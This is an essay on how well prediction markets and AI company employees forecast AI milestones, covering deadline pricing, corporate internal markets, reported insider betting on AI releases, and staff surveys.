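Most AI milestone contracts carry a deadline, and Fan and colleagues found that traders often expected the geopolitical events in their sample but got the date wrong. One day before the first public report of an event, the median price was 10% for contracts whose deadline fell within a day after the event and 78% for contracts whose deadline was at least 90 days after it.

Traders also made the opposite mistake. In mid-January 2026 the contract for a US strike on Iran by the end of that month reached 78%, and it resolved No. The contract for a strike by 28 February traded near 60% at the end of January but had fallen to 7% the day before the strike. For each of 42 events, Fan and colleagues took the first deadline priced at 50% or more as the market's expected date. These dates fell a median of 18 days after the events. Heavily traded contracts gave no earlier warning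 than thinly traded ones, so more trading in AI contracts might not fix the problem.

Scoring on a single deadline can also distort a comparison between a team and a market. If an AI company releases a model on 29 June, a contract for release by 30 June might have stood at 10% two days earlier, while one for December stood at 80%. A team that had said 40% for June would look better than the market on that contract, even if its members merely thought releases usually come soon. The team and the market would score about the same on the December contract.

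The remedy is to read all the deadlines on one question together, as Fan and colleagues do. Suppose contracts on a release trade at 30% for 31 March and 60% for 30 June. The chance of no release is then 70% by the end of March and 40% by the end of June. If the daily chance is constant in between, the chance of no release by 30 April, 30 of the 91 days later, is:

0.70 × (0.40/0.70)^(30/91) = 0.58

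The market's forecast for the end of April is therefore 42%, although no contract has that deadline. An organiser can ask the team for a forecast for the same date and compare the two.

In the geopolitical data, this method gave better warnings than a single contract. Fan and colleagues asked which days would be followed by an event within a week. Forecasts from the full set of deadlines had a Brier score of 0.033, against 0.062 for the price of the contract with the nearest suitable deadline. Even so, when these forecasts caught half of the events, only about one in four of their warnings was right.

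Prices also held almost no information about when an event would happen until it was already priced as likely. When the price implied a chance below 20% that the event would happen at all, spreading that chance evenly over the remaining days predicted the date better than the market did. Distant AI milestones often start at such prices. A team with a good sense of how long companies take to publish a model's scores after finishing it would have its best chance of beating the market at these prices, even if it agreed with traders about whether the milestone would come.

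## What people inside AI companies know

Traders have to guess when an AI company will publish a model's scores, while some of its employees can look at the schedule. A launch date or a finished evaluation is a settled fact that the company has not yet made public. Employees also make research judgments about what the next model will be able to do, and these can be wrong.

Employees have a clear edge over the market when they know facts that are already settled. Suppose a contract on a release by Friday trades at 20 cents. An employee who has seen the launch plan and is 95% sure of it expects to gain 75 cents a share. Five unrelated bets like this would all win by luck only about once in 3,000 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for such a streak. A researcher whose general knowledge of the field justifies a 50% estimate when the market price is 40 cents expects to gain only 10 cents a share,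 and would need about 200 independent questions to show that the edge was real.

### Employee markets against in-house experts

The best data on employees' forecasts come from outside AI. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) covers internal markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a company that makes fuel, chemicals and paper. At Google, 1,465 employees traded between 2005 and 2007, mostly on whether the company would meet quarterly goals, such as a target number of Gmail users. Ford invited staff from marketing, engineering and design to forecast weekly sales of six models. At Koch, 57 hand-picked employees traded on outcomes such as economic statistics and the price of spandex in China.

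Ford already had an expert who made official sales forecasts. At Google and Koch, knowledgeable employees set the ranges or thresholds in the contracts so that every outcome looked equally likely, which implies a median forecast. The table compares these expert forecasts with market prices from about the same time. The weights come from a regression of the outcome on both forecasts. An organiser could run the same regression to test whether an AI team's forecasts add information to the market's.

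| Company and subject | Market's squared error compared with the expert's | Weight on the market | Weight on the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, car sales | 26% lower | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Google, demand for products | 27% lower | 1.12 | −0.38 |
| Koch, economic figures (ranges) | 8% lower | 1.01 | −0.11 |
| Koch, economic figures (one threshold) | 9% lower | 1.16 | −0.27 |

The markets were more accurate than the experts in every comparison, although with only 78 forecasts, the result at Ford could be chance (p = 0.10). Ford's expert still added information (weight 0.38, standard error 0.08) because few of the traders could see the official forecast and use it. The experts at Google and Koch added nothing, but they may have put less effort into setting a contract's ranges than Ford's expert put into a forecast that the factories relied on.

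These comparisons show that many employees can beat one designated colleague, and Koch's 57 traders were close to a small expert team themselves. Because everyone involved was an insider, the comparisons don't test whether employees would beat an outside market.

The staff biases matter more for AI. Google's employees were too optimistic, and almost all of the bias came from contracts on whether projects would finish on time. The regression implies that when such a contract traded at 50 cents, the project finished on time only about a quarter of the time. Members of the project team and their friends made about 10% of trades, leaned optimistic and did not reliably make money. Programmers and staff at the main offices, who knew the company well but had less at stake, traded against the bias and earned higher returns. So an AI researcher may forecast a colleague's model better than the colleague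 does.

Mood also affected prices in Google's internal market. When the company's shares rose 2%, contracts on good outcomes traded three to four points higher the next day, but this effect soon vanished. The market's overall optimism also faded by the end of the sample, as experienced traders bet against it and unsuccessful ones dropped out. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found optimism at Ford too in their draft, but in the journal version (2015) they report it only at Google. Koch appears in that version as "Firm X".

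Employees were sometimes more realistic than their managers. Google failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees trading in its internal markets had bet heavily against that goal. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four cases at different companies in which senior managers closed or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. An AI company would have similar reasons to avoid a market on its next flagship model. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the record of corporate markets as mixed.

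### Bets before AI releases

The Information reported that accounts bet on an OpenAI release in the week before GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and that the trades added to suspicions about employees of OpenAI and Google. The bets fit the pattern of people trading on a decision already made, but nobody has publicly identified the account owners.

OpenAI's web browser launch in 2025 drew larger bets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* cites an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which found that 13 wallets opened within 40 hours of the announcement bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. Across all OpenAI products, Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

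These figures are grounds for suspicion, and the browser bets are hard to explain as luck. But an analyst who looks for suspicious accounts after a launch already knows the right date. If dozens of new accounts had bet on various dates, the analyst would notice only the ones that happened to be right. Traders can also follow leaks in the press, and one person can own several wallets.

The strongest evidence is OpenAI's dismissal of an employee in February 2026, which Wired reported first. According to Gizmodo's summary, an internal investigation found that the person had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". A company's finding against its own employee is much better evidence than the timing of a wallet's trades. But the report doesn't identify the employee or the contracts, or give the size of the bets, so it can't confirm that insiders made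 the GPT-5.2 trades.

All the AI bets with reported details were on release dates. In the two cases where the timing was reported, the bets were placed within about a week of the event. None of these cases is evidence that staff bet successfully on what a model would be able to do a year later.

The rules have since tightened. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that OpenAI had changed its policy to ban such bets explicitly before it fired the employee. Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, banks and other firms and found that few had explicit rules. *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in March Polymarket prohibited trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by anyone who can influence the outcome. Kalshi had already fined a user for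 trading on inside information from a job with the YouTube star MrBeast, and it announced technology to block politicians, athletes and others from certain markets. Those markets were on politics and sport, so the announcement did not protect AI contracts. The enforcement director of the US futures regulator said that insider trading law applies to prediction markets.

If the rules stop insiders from trading, prices in prediction markets on AI will contain less inside information, and an outside team will find them easier to beat. If the rules deter only people who fear losing their jobs, the insiders who still trade will be those most willing to take risks, and they may know less than the colleagues who stay out.

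### Olympiad gold, July 2025

The 2025 Olympiad result shows how a contract's wording can keep its price from reflecting inside knowledge. Some staff knew their model's result before the public did, but the real-money contracts required certification by outside bodies. An OpenAI employee who had seen the model's graded solutions, bought Yes on Polymarket and held the position would have lost nearly the whole stake.

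A price rise before the announcement would therefore have been weak evidence of a leak, and a flat price would not have ruled one out. The play-money market that resolved based on press reports was a better place to look for signs of a leak. Another play-money market once put the chance of an AI winning gold at 45%, but that doesn't show what traders thought during the 2025 contest.

The wording remained a problem. Polymarket's contract on an AI gold medal in 2026 again relied on the IMO Grand Challenge's website. Orrery's *The market moved*, a page that tracks Polymarket prices, shows the contract at 73 cents. Two companies' models had already reached the gold standard in 2025, so the 27-cent gap below a dollar may reflect doubts about certification as much as doubts about ability.

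### The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, has a better record of dated forecasts. Several play-money markets covered it in early 2026. In February, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave 75% to no proof, 20% to people and AI working together and 3% to AI alone. It had only 16 traders and required publication in a prestigious journal, so its price partly reflected publication delays. In April, Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3%. In June, a market listed by Coinrithm gave a 41.9% chance that AI would settle the hypothesis before 2035. Spread evenly over time, that implies about a 3% chance by the end of 2026.

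Public signs of progress came in late summer. On 12 August Howlett, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, reported that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis. The table combines this with dates from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

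| Date in 2026 | Event or forecast |
|---|---|
| July | Metaculus users expect a proof in the 2040s |
| 12 August | Scientific American reports Claude's progress on a related problem |
| 6 October | OpenAI announces 722 manuscripts solving open problems, one of them on the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" |
| Mid-October | The mathematician Terence Tao suggests 2050 |
| 16 November | Last entry in Levent Alpöge's timeline of the work, a proof of the generalized hypothesis |
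| Days before 20 November | Metaculus users expect a proof in 2035 |
| 20 November | Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announces the proof |

The Metaculus forecast moved several years earlier between July and November, but the results published in August and October are enough to explain that. The forecast was still at 2035 days before BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic researcher says Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) reported the announcement, even though Alpöge's timeline puts the last step four days before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many Metaculus users update rarely, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still far from 2026. These isolated readings could miss a small late movement, and an event study would need a continuous price series.

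Kalshi's real-money contract on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, gives a second check. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie reporting that the market's implied chance of a resolution before 2028 jumped from 5% to more than 50% in about a week, after the Riemann proof. Someone at Anthropic who knew about the proof in advance could have guessed that the price would rise and bought at 5%. Either nobody did so on a scale that moved the price, or the market was too small and obscure to attract such a trader. Mowshowitz had not known that the market existed, and thinks 5% was too low and the new price is too high.

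Alpöge's timeline also shows how a research judgment became a settled fact. It begins with one of OpenAI's public results of 6 October and ends on 16 November. In between, Anthropic staff who followed the work had growing reason to expect a proof, based on an unreleased model that outsiders couldn't test. Measuring their judgment would require a probability they wrote down in October, and Alpöge's announcement doesn't include one.

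Outside expertise didn't make up for a lack of inside information. Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested a date 15 years later than the Metaculus crowd's. Peter Wildeford posted a Claude forecast that put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%, while spreading the crowd's 2035 median evenly over time would have given about 0.9%. Mowshowitz argues that the forecast's biggest mistake was not accounting for why someone might be asking, since a question about an unlikely event with a very short deadline can itself be a sign that the event has already happened.

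### What staff say they expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and a sample of 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions (sample sizes from Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The table also includes two results from a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

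| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults | How to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% | Someone has to decide what counts |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% (those with jobs) | Ask again in 2030 |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% | Official statistics in 2031 |

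None of these can be scored properly yet. The Riemann proof came three months after the survey, and many people would call it a Nobel-level discovery, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The share of respondents who expect something is also different from the probability that it will happen. If every employee put the chance at 55%, all of them would say they expected it, and the headline figure would be 100%. Some of the staff may also have known about unpublished results in August, in which case their answers were partly based on what had already happened.

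Anthropic employees' forecasts about work aren't directly comparable with those of US adults, because the two groups have different jobs. Many Anthropic employees write code, which AI already does well. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff and 26% of US adults said it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Staff forecasts could therefore be accurate for their own jobs but not for other people's.

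The forecast in METR's (2026) survey of AI use can be checked sooner. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR can repeat the question then, though the answers will again be people's own estimates. METR's staff gave the lowest figures of any group, and METR suspects this is because they remember earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

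Anthropic has also used a small in-house panel for a safety decision. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model could automate research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The employees judged whether modest improvements in tooling would let the model do an entry-level researcher's job within three months. Those three months have passed, so Anthropic could now compare each person's answer with what happened, though it would need an outside judge because no public benchmark settles the question.

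The few inside judgments that can be checked are not consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Alex Wei of OpenAI was too pessimistic about the Olympiad, while Ajeya Cotra, after joining METR, guessed a time horizon that so far looks much too long. Häggström recalls that in 2024 an OpenAI employee suggested that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called this misleading. The employee was right, but the suggestion can't be scored as a forecast because it had no date or probability.

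### Incentives and shared assumptions

Insiders' incentives can bias a forecast in either direction. An AI company gains when customers and investors expect fast progress, so there is reason to discount optimistic forecasts from its staff. In the survey of 16 employees, the incentive ran the other way, because a lower estimate of the model's abilities made it easier for Anthropic to conclude that the risk from automated research was very low. Loyalty can also bias people who have no commercial motive. Google's project teams tended to be optimistic about their own deadlines, either because they wanted to impress managers or because they believed in their colleagues.

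Confidentiality keeps the best-informed forecasts from being published. One participant in the 2022 expert tournament skipped a question because they already knew GPT-4's unpublished score. Employees who follow the rules will do the same, or will give a forecast that leaves out what they know. Published staff forecasts therefore come disproportionately from people with little confidential knowledge, and their accuracy may understate what people inside the company know.

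Shared assumptions reduce the value of asking many employees. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found strong correlations in trading among Google employees who sat within a few feet of one another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has created a common set of beliefs among staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). People who expect fast progress are also more likely to apply to Anthropic.

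If the errors of any two employees had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 1,334 forecasts would be hardly more accurate than the average of 16. Adding a few outsiders with different assumptions could improve the forecast more than adding another thousand employees.

A company could test its staff's research judgment without revealing secrets. Before a training run begins, employees would record probabilities for the finished model's benchmark scores, and the company would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file so that anyone could later check that it hadn't been changed. After the model's release, the company would publish all the forecasts alongside the market prices from the day the forecasts were made. Nobody can know a model's scores before its training starts, so any advantage over the market would come mainly from judgment about the research.
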